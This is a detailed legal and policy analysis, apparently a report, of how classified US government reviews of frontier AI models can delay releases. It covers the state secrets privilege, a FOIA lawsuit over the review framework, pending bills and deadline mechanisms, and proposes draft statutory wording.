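If the government decides that even the judge should not use the evidence, it can invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it remove information from a lawsuit if disclosure would endanger national security. The head of the responsible department must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege.

The Supreme Court established the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). A military aircraft carrying secret equipment had crashed in Georgia in 1948, and the widows of three civilians on board wanted the accident report. The Court let the Air Force withhold the report, and the justices did not read it before deciding. The families obtained it about half a century later. It described poor maintenance and revealed little about the equipment. Judges today are more likely to read the disputed material, but they still defer heavily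 to the government's prediction that disclosure would cause harm.

A successful claim of the state secrets privilege removes the evidence for both sides, so an agency that relied on a secret test result could not use it to justify a hold. This sometimes helps the company, but a court can dismiss the whole lawsuit if the company can't prove its case without the secret, if the secret would give the government a valid defence, or if a trial would risk exposing it.

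*General Dynamics v. United States* (2011) shows a risk for developers that test their models under government contracts. The Navy had cancelled a stealth aircraft project and demanded its money back, saying that the contractors had defaulted. They replied that the government had withheld what it knew about stealth technology. Trying that defence in court would have exposed military secrets, so the Supreme Court left both sides in the position they were in when the case began. The contractors kept the money the Navy wanted back but could not recover what they said it owed them. If a court did the same in a developer's case, the model would stay on hold.

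### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

People outside the review cannot challenge a hold on somebody else's model, but they can use the Freedom of Information Act to ask for the review's rules. The act entitles anyone to request federal records, and agencies may withhold only what falls under one of its nine exemptions.

On 7 August 2026, Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asked the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau for the complete text of the framework within 20 working days. The cyber office replied on 17 August that it would need longer and would not give the request priority, according to Protect Democracy's court filing (2026). The group appealed the next day. Slow answers are normal. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier* reports that the government's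 FOIA backlog reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, when the Education Department took an average of 171 days to answer a simple request.

Protect Democracy sued all four agencies on 1 September and asked for an order to speed up the work. It argued that new models appear every few weeks, so rules released on an ordinary timetable would come too late to inform anybody. In its complaint, the group says it wants the framework, the terms of participation, the participants' names and the criteria for access, but not classified information, including the benchmark and the threshold.

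The science office soon released 132 pages. Marcus found that they revealed almost nothing except that its director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had been part of the discussions. In a joint report to the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories:

- the text of the framework;
- the terms on which AI companies join GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software flaws;
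- documents identifying the trusted partners;
- records of the legal authority for both programmes.

On 30 October the cyber office answered for all four agencies. It had found 30 records with 60 pages and would release none of them, even in part. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the accompanying index, which lists each record and the government's reasons for withholding it:

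| Record | Pages | Withheld as classified? | Other grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | Yes (Exemption 1) | A secrecy statute (3); internal deliberations and privilege (5) |
| A draft executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | No | Internal deliberations and privilege (5) |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, June to September | 46 | Yes (Exemption 1) | A secrecy statute (3); confidential business information (4) |

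The index lists nothing described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. The government cited only the draft order as the legal authority for the two programmes, and it wrote that draft nine days before the President signed the final version.

The national security claim for the framework is surprising because a White House official had called the document unclassified on 3 August. Exemption 1 depends on the classification standards in Executive Order 13526, according to the Department of Justice's guide to the Act. Officials may classify a record after someone requests it, but only document by document and under the direction of the agency's head, deputy head or senior security official. They may have done this, or a few sentences in the framework may have been classified all along. The letter's warning of "grave damage to national security" also matches none of the order's three classification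 levels.

The other grounds for withholding the framework have weaknesses too. Exemption 5 protects communications within the government, but officials had gone through the document with AI companies in August. Its protection for deliberations covers advice given before a decision, and this document appears to be the decision. The privilege for presidential communications is broader and may give the government a better argument. The secrecy statute is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government. It seems unlikely to cover seven pages of the government's own procedure.

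The government has a stronger case for withholding the partners' names. It says it took them from confidential customer lists. Even so, the court could order it to release a message with the names removed.

The index describes these 28 messages as identifying partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model", so the government has been recording some of its access decisions in writing. A developer that received an unfavourable one might have the formal decision it needs to sue.

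Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November. The judge can reject the index as too vague or read the records privately, and a seven-page framework would not take long to read. The process can still be slow. In *Center for Public Integrity v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2020), the requester won an early order for quick disclosure, but it covered only non-exempt records. The suit began in 2019, and in August 2020 the judge was still asking to read disputed pages because the government had not explained them properly in its index.

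If Protect Democracy wins, smaller developers may learn how to enter the review and what they must agree to, but they still won't know the threshold.

### What Congress and the auditors can see

Members of Congress can see classified information without a clearance by virtue of their office, but their staff need clearances. The law requires the executive to keep the two intelligence committees informed about intelligence activities. It is debatable whether an NSA test of a commercial chatbot is an intelligence activity, and the committees that oversee the Commerce Department may have to ask separately. Congress can issue subpoenas or withhold money, but officials often delay and may brief only a few senior members. According to Protect Democracy, Congress had not seen the framework when the suit began.

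Inspectors general investigate their own agencies and have broad rights to see agency records, including secret ones. The NSA's inspector general could check whether testers applied the same threshold to every company, and the Commerce Department's could examine CAISI and the June export controls. The Defense Secretary can stop some inquiries on national security grounds but must tell Congress. The National Cyber Director's office is harder to investigate because it is part of the Executive Office of the President, which has no inspector general.

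The Government Accountability Office can examine secret programmes for Congress and often publishes an unclassified version of its report. It can sue for records that an agency withholds, except those about activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. CAISI would therefore be easier for it to audit than the NSA.

None of these bodies can order the government to lift a hold, and their reports usually take months. But they can compare several developers' files, which a judge hearing one company's case normally cannot do. A developer that suspects officials of favouring a rival should probably take its complaint to an inspector general or a congressional committee while it keeps negotiating over its own model.

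## Writing a statute that prevents delay

A developer that challenges a hold in court may wait months for a ruling, so Congress could help by deciding in advance what happens when a review runs late. Executive Order 14409 does not specify this, and any President can revoke it. A statute would be harder to undo and could give developers rights enforceable in court.

Four bills show what members of Congress have considered so far:

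- Mitt Romney's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), would have let a new Commerce Department office review models and prohibit their release.
- Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would make developers take part in a testing programme at the Energy Department.
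- Mark Warner's bill, which he introduced in the U.S. Senate in July 2026, would give the NSA access to models before release.
- Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

None of the four contains a clause that expressly stops classification from delaying a release, but anyone drafting such a clause can borrow plenty from older laws.

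### What older reviews do when time runs out

| Review | Time limit | If the government is late | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign investment | 45 days, then 45 for an investigation, 15 more in extraordinary cases and 15 for the President | No automatic clearance | Officials investigated 128 of the 233 deals notified in 2023 |
| Large mergers | 30 days, or 30 days after the companies answer a request for more information | The companies may complete the deal | Officials made such requests for about 2% of deals in the 2023 fiscal year |
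| Export licences | 90 days to decide or send the case to the President | The exporter keeps waiting | The average was 38 days in the 2023 fiscal year, but thousands of cases stalled in 2025 |
| New drugs | A goal of 6 or 10 months, usually counted from the end of a 60-day filing check | The company keeps waiting | The median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001 |
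| New industrial chemicals | 90 days, which officials can double | Until 2016 the maker could go ahead; now it must wait | Officials finished fewer than a tenth on time from 2017 to 2022 |

A deadline achieves little if nothing happens when an agency misses it. In *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986), the Labor Department had 120 days to decide whether a county had misspent a grant, and it took far longer. The Supreme Court held that the department could still recover the money, because Congress had not specified any consequence for lateness. Romney's bill also gives officials a deadline, 90 days to review a model, without specifying what happens if they miss it. A developer could argue that it was then free to release the model, since the bill punishes only the release of a prohibited one. But few companies would want to rely on that argument while officials might still prohibit the model.

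Deadlines can also make decisions worse. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) disputed the finding using its own data. If Carpenter is right, officials who are short of time sometimes stop looking too soon. Outsiders would have more trouble noticing this in a classified review than in a drug review, where doctors eventually see the side effects.

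Deemed clearance enforces a review deadline by letting a company proceed if the government does not act in time. Companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then wait 30 days. Officials who need longer can send a detailed request for information, and the companies can complete the deal 30 days after both have answered it. Officials must go to court to stop them. Similarly, a company may begin the first human trials of a drug 30 days after submitting its plans to the FDA, unless the agency orders a hold.

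The main weakness is that officials may object just to keep their options open. Companies may also give up their right to proceed. Merging companies often sign timing agreements promising to wait another two or three months, because they would rather negotiate than face a lawsuit. An AI developer that sells to the government reviewing its models would have even more reason to agree. A statute could require such promises to be in writing and cap the extra days.

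### Pauses, restarts and classified work

A deadline does little to prevent delay if officials control when the clock runs. Romney's 90 days would begin only when an official accepted the developer's notice, so time spent waiting for acceptance would not count against the deadline. Foreign-investment reviews also start on acceptance, and the parties usually spend time beforehand revising a draft. An AI statute could instead start the clock when the developer provides access and give the agency two working days to identify anything missing.

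Officials can also restart a review by persuading a company to withdraw and apply again. Companies withdrew 57 foreign-investment notices in 2023 and refiled most of them. Nippon Steel refiled its bid for U.S. Steel in September 2024, which moved the decision past that year's presidential election, and President Biden blocked the deal in January 2025. Refiling is formally the company's choice, but a company that declines may face an immediate refusal. A limit of one restart per model would keep some flexibility while preventing repeated refilings from extending a 30-day review to a year.

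Export-licence rules exclude some activities from the 90 days, including checks on the foreign buyer and some consultations with other governments, so an application can wait much longer than 90 days and still be officially on time. Some pauses are reasonable. If a developer takes a week to answer a question that testers need answered, that week should not count towards the government's deadline. The pause should end when the answer arrives, and the statute should cap the total paused time.

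The statute should list the activities that cannot stop the review clock: clearing people, approving rooms and computers, marking documents, and agreeing on what may leave the secure room. Under a rule that says only that classification alone cannot extend a review, officials could call the delay "interagency coordination" or "quality control", since a late report nearly always has more than one cause. The agency should have to prove, using a dated log of each step, that a delay had a cause not on the list.

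Foreign-investment law shows that agencies can do classified work within a deadline. The Director of National Intelligence must analyse the threat from a deal within 30 days after the committee accepts the notice. The analysis is often classified, but the law does not pause the committee's deadline while officials write it or add classification markings. The law does pause the deadline during a government shutdown.

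### Cleared staff and usable summaries

An agency is more likely to meet its deadline if it has cleared staff and approved computers before a model arrives. Congress could require the agency to sponsor several engineers at each large developer for clearances, keep a classified test system ready, and rehearse once a year. But Congress might impose these duties without funding them.

Warner's bill would create an AI Risk Board to decide which capabilities make a model dangerous enough for the law to cover. The Commerce Department would have to sponsor every member for a Top Secret clearance, and the board would have to meet within 120 days of the law's enactment. Industry clearances at that level take about twice that long on average. The outside experts could attend the first meeting, but many would probably have to leave when the discussion turned to classified tests.

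Drug companies have helped pay for the FDA's reviewers since 1992, and approval times fell afterwards. AI developers could pay a similar fee, but an agency that depends on a handful of companies for money may hesitate to upset them. The FDA negotiates its fee programme with industry every five years. Congress could avoid similar bargaining by setting the AI fee itself.

Requiring an unclassified summary would help the developer's engineers most, but an agency could comply with one uninformative sentence. In criminal cases, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets prosecutors replace secret evidence with an unclassified substitute only if the defendant can still mount substantially the same defence. If no substitute is good enough and the government will not disclose the original, the judge can dismiss the charges. An AI statute could similarly bar an agency from holding back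 a model because of a finding unless it had adequately summarised that finding. The agency could still keep the finding secret if it gave up the hold. For the rare finding that nobody can safely summarise, such as one about bomb design, the agency could brief the developer's cleared staff instead.

Warner's bill contains wording that could help prevent delay, but applies it only to a pilot scheme for sharing intelligence with companies about threats to the supply chains of models that the government buys. The bill would require the NSA to "tailor, sanitize, or downgrade" what it shares under the scheme, and suggests "tear lines and segregable summaries". A tear line is a point in a document below which the text is safe for wider circulation. The scheme would not help a developer whose own model had failed a test. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill calls for "standardized and classified testing"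 and would give developers a formal report on the risks that testers find, but it does not require an unclassified version of that report.

A summary can also get stuck between agencies. In export licensing, an agency that gives no recommendation within 30 days counts as having no objection. Congress could not simply copy this rule, because a weapons secret should not be declassified just because an agency failed to reply. But it could let a named senior official settle the summary's wording if an agency had not replied within three days.

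### Courts, compensation and reports to Congress

Requiring a court order before any block would force officials to act rather than wait. Merger law works this way, and *Freedman* requires the same of film censorship. The leaked bill that Anthropic was circulating in October 2026 took the same approach. According to The Next Web, the government could block a model under the bill only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

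A dangerous model could still do harm while a court was deciding, but a temporary hold of about five working days would deal with that problem. A judge would also have difficulty testing secret evidence that only one side had seen. This problem is harder, though a precise legal standard would help. In *Renewable NW v. Hegseth*, a case about the Defense Department's security review of construction projects, a judge refused to dismiss the challenge and granted a preliminary injunction. The judge wrote that the review was "not a black box", because Congress had defined an unacceptable risk, such as a structure that would endanger air safety in connection with the department's activities. A statute that let officials block a model for "national security reasons" would give a judge much less to apply.

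Compensation would help a developer that had lost sales, as it can help an inventor under a secrecy order, but it might not make officials work faster. Court awards against the government usually come from a permanent central fund, so the agency responsible for the delay may pay nothing. The awards could be enormous, and if the agency did have to pay them, its officials might clear a dangerous model to protect their budget. Refunding the review fee would be a milder penalty. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must refund its fee when it is late reviewing a new chemical, but this has not made it finish its reviews on time.

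Reports to Congress are the weakest safeguard for a developer that is waiting, since they arrive afterwards and a committee cannot lift a hold. They are more useful for showing whether delays are common. The annual reports on foreign investment, for example, show how many companies refile. The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Secretary to notify Congress within three days of suspending a model and to report twice a year on how the power was used. These notices could have classified annexes, which might contain all the useful information.

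### What the bills and company proposals provide

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint comes closest to supplying the missing clause. As Khan reprints it, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models within a period set by statute. If CAISI missed that deadline because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty. Waiting for someone to mark a document or approve a secure room would presumably count as one of the "other constraints", but a statute should make this explicit.

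Eight days later, Anthropic published a framework based on aviation safety, under which the government could block or reverse the release of models that failed its tests. In September, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act in the House. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the bill would give the NSA full access to powerful models before release, to check whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Another bill would create an AI Safety Board and provide 45 days of access.

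The table leaves a dash where the accounts by Khan, Mills and The Next Web do not cover a term.

| Text | Access before release | Reviewer | Power to block | Deadline to finish | Classified information | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, September 2025 | No fixed period | Energy Department | Only against developers that do not take part | None | Classified tests; a report to the developer | Introduced |
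| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | Congress would set it | CAISI | None | Yes; the developer may release if CAISI misses it | Classified computers for testing | Proposal |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | — | — | Yes, before or after release | — | — | Proposal |
| Warner's bill, July 2026 | At least 21 days | NSA | None, but daily fines | None | Clearances for the board; limits on what researchers publish | In committee |
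| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | None | Licensed private assessors | Temporary orders by the Commerce Secretary | Orders expire | Classified annexes for Congress | Introduced |
| American AI Security Act, September 2026 | — | NSA | — | — | — | Introduced |
| Anthropic's leaked bill, October 2026 | — | Evaluators without a licence | Only through a court | — | — | Draft; Anthropic promised to revise part of it |

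Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would not have to wait for the government before a release, and officials who wanted to stop a model would have to act quickly. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order, which would lapse after 45 days at most. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. Only after that decision could the Secretary issue a final order, which would last 90 days and be renewable. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts, so if officials could not prepare their secret evidence in time for the hearing, the first order would expire and the developer could go ahead.

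At the hearing, the Secretary would have to give the developer "all information on which the Secretary relied". The bill makes no exception for classified information. Read literally, this is the strongest disclosure rule in any of the four bills. But judges usually defer to the executive on clearances and would probably expect Congress to say plainly if it meant to change that. The clause would be safer if it let cleared staff read the evidence and gave everyone else a summary.

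The bill would also make these orders the "exclusive means" by which any official, including the President, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. LawAI, a legal research group, argues that Congress should stop officials from using powers not designed for frontier AI, "with no due process for the affected company". The exclusivity clause would partly do this. It might have prevented the June directive against Anthropic, unless the Commerce Department had said it was acting against a lesser danger. But until the Secretary issued a final order, developers could challenge a provisional one in court only on constitutional grounds.

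Congress has little time left to pass these bills, which will lapse when its current term ends on 3 January 2027. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in September that the window for action before the midterm elections was "essentially shut". Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing for a vote on their AI bill that month (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Sponsors who have to reintroduce their bills in January could easily add a clause on classification.

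### Warner's 21 days and the missing guidance

Policy Soup's *S. 5061 (119th)* (2026) shows that Warner's bill, S. 5061, went to the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill does not quite set a short, fixed review, although it appears to.

The bill would require a developer to give the NSA's AI Security Center access to a frontier model, including the weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. The NSA would then share "voluntary security guidance" based on its tests, but the bill sets no deadline for this guidance. A developer that broke the access rule would pay at least $100,000 for each day its model was on the market without the guidance.

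A developer that gave access on time would not have broken the rule, so it could release the model on schedule and owe nothing, even if the guidance never came. For this developer, the bill works almost like deemed clearance. But a developer that gave access a day late would face a fine that kept growing until the NSA acted, so the size of the fine would depend on how busy the NSA was or how long the agency took to remove secrets from the guidance.

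Before suing, the Attorney General would have to give the developer seven days to correct the violation. The developer could do so only by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access. That would be a severe remedy for a short delay, especially if thousands of businesses were already using the model.

Developers and the NSA could also disagree about when access begins under the bill. If a developer sent the weights on time but forgot a software library, the NSA might say that the 21 days had not started. Cautious lawyers would probably advise their clients to wait for the guidance in any case, and the "voluntary" guidance would then work like a licence.

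Two changes would fix most of this. The fine should depend on how many days late the access was, and the NSA should have to issue its guidance within the 21 days or confirm in writing that it has none.

### One late review under three texts

Suppose a developer gives the government access to a model on 1 March 2027 and plans to release it on 31 March. The testers find that the safeguards sometimes fail, and they finish a report classified Secret on 26 March. The agencies then argue about the summary until 30 April, so for five weeks the developer knows there is a problem but doesn't know what it is.

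Under Warner's bill, the developer could release the model on 31 March without a fine, because it gave access 30 days ahead. But if it did not supply a necessary software library until 12 March, the NSA could argue that it gave only 19 days' access. If the guidance arrived with the summary on 30 April, the fine for the previous 30 days would be at least $3 million. The developer could avoid the dispute by postponing the launch to 2 April. A large company might prefer to pay, because $100,000 a day is small compared with the revenue from a leading model.

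Suppose Congress adopted OpenAI's blueprint and chose a 30-day limit. CAISI could not block the release, so the developer could go ahead on 31 March whether or not the evaluation was finished. But OpenAI also expects developers to publish the findings and explain how they responded, which this developer could not do. CAISI might also claim that it finished on time because the testers signed their report on 26 March. A statute should therefore count a review as finished only when the developer has received a result it can use.

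The FRONTIER Act would not require the developer to wait. To stop the launch, the Secretary would have to make a preliminary determination that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill uses the same casualty and damage thresholds for such a risk as California's SB 53. An occasional failure to refuse to write exploits might not qualify. If it did, and the Secretary served a provisional order on 30 March, the developer could ask for a hearing the next day and would be entitled to a decision by 30 April. To win, the Secretary would need the agencies to release the evidence by then. If the Secretary had not decided by 14 May, the order would lapse. A final order issued on 30 April would last until 29 July unless renewed.

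Under Warner's proposal, the delay over the summary would leave a developer exposed to a fine if it had made a small mistake. OpenAI's version would allow the model to be released with an unexplained fault. The FRONTIER Act is the only one of the three that would weaken the government's own case if agencies could not agree on what to disclose.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would give the developer no date to rely on. It forbids anyone not taking part in the testing programme from releasing a model, with a fine of at least $1 million a day. But it does not specify whether a developer that releases a model during a test still counts as taking part.

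### Whether deemed clearance rewards a slow agency

Khan makes the main argument against deemed clearance. She describes OpenAI's proposal as "a mandate whose failure mode is automatic permission". The review would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, for instance when several companies released models in the same month. Developers could cause this by submitting their models together. She accepts that there is value in not letting a single government censor block a company's release. But she points out that publishing the findings will not prevent a catastrophe, and that liability will not undo the damage afterward.

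Safety groups would probably agree with her. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI (2026) and other organisations called for binding standards and more examination of models before companies deploy them, including internally. They did not discuss deadlines, but automatic release would be hard to reconcile with examining models first.

A review with no deadline is in effect a licensing requirement, whatever the statute calls it. Officials will be blamed if they approve a dangerous model, but hardly anyone will notice if they delay a safe one. Secrecy strengthens the incentive to delay, because the developer cannot tell whether officials have found a danger in its model or have not yet looked at it.

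Congress has tried both rules for new industrial chemicals. Until 2016, a company could start production after 90 days if the EPA had not acted, and critics complained that chemicals reached the market with little evidence that they were safe. Congress then required the EPA to decide on every new chemical. GAO found in 2023 that the agency had finished fewer than a tenth of these reviews within 90 days. The comparison is imperfect, because the new law also demanded more from each review and the agency was short of staff. Still, it suggests that ending deemed clearance does not give an agency the capacity to review everything on time.

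Merger law offers a better answer to Khan's objection. In 2021, when the Federal Trade Commission had more filings than it could handle, it began warning some companies that its investigations would continue after the waiting period and that they would complete their deals at their own risk. Deemed clearance allowed the companies to proceed, but it did not mean the deals were lawful. An AI statute could likewise allow a model's release on day 31 while testing continued, and the government could still seek a court order if it found a serious problem.

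This works only if the government can still do something useful after release. If a model runs on its developer's own computers, the developer can withdraw it within hours, as Anthropic did in June. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so there is a good case for a longer review of powerful open-weight models, which the current framework reportedly leaves out. Even a closed model could give someone dangerous instructions before the developer withdraws it, so the government would still need an emergency power.

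The capacity problem also looks manageable. If the five or so leading developers each submitted six models a year, and each of the 30 reviews took the full 30 days, two or three would be under way at any time. Khan estimates that the draft that the FRONTIER Act came from implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, or over $3 million per review. CAISI's present budget of $10 million would provide about $330,000 per review. Money alone would not produce experts with clearances, but Congress could plausibly fund enough teams to handle a busy month.

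Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic release. This is a sensible compromise if officials can use it only once. Otherwise it may become routine. This has happened with the second stage of foreign-investment reviews, which more than half of notified deals reached in 2023. The best default for a closed model is therefore a 30-day review, one short extension for a stated technical reason, and then release unless a court orders otherwise.

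### A draft clause

A statute could put this into effect with wording like the following:

> (1) The agency must finish its review within 30 days after the developer gives it access to the model. A review is finished when the developer receives the result and an unclassified summary of any finding against the model.
>
> (2) The agency may not pause or extend this period to classify, mark or declassify information, clear a person, approve a facility or computer system, or obtain another agency's consent to a disclosure.
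>
> (3) The period pauses while the agency waits for the developer to provide an answer the agency needs to complete a test, but for no more than 10 days in total.
>
> (4) The head of the agency may extend the period once, by up to 14 days, after giving the developer a written reason that paragraph (2) does not exclude.
>
> (5) When the period ends, the developer may release the model unless a court has ordered otherwise. No official may use another law to prevent the release on the ground that the review is unfinished.
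>
> (6) The agency may ask a court to restrict the model at any time, before or after release. It may not rely on a finding unless it has given the developer an unclassified summary of it or, if a judge agrees that no safe summary is possible, has briefed the developer's cleared staff.

All four bills lack the second paragraph. It would not force anyone to disclose a secret, since an agency could still take more time for its paperwork, but the developer would no longer have to wait. The last sentence of paragraph (5) would keep the Commerce Department from sending an export-control letter on day 31 unless it had a separate reason, such as a sale to a hostile government.

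For open-weight models, Congress could double the periods in paragraphs (1) and (4). It should also delay the whole clause until the agency has a working test system, perhaps six months after enactment, because otherwise the first few reviews would end in automatic release.

No statute can stop an official from calling a company and asking it to wait. But a developer with a legal right to release its model on a known date would find it easier to ask for the reason in writing, and its customers and investors could see that any further delay came from a separate request.
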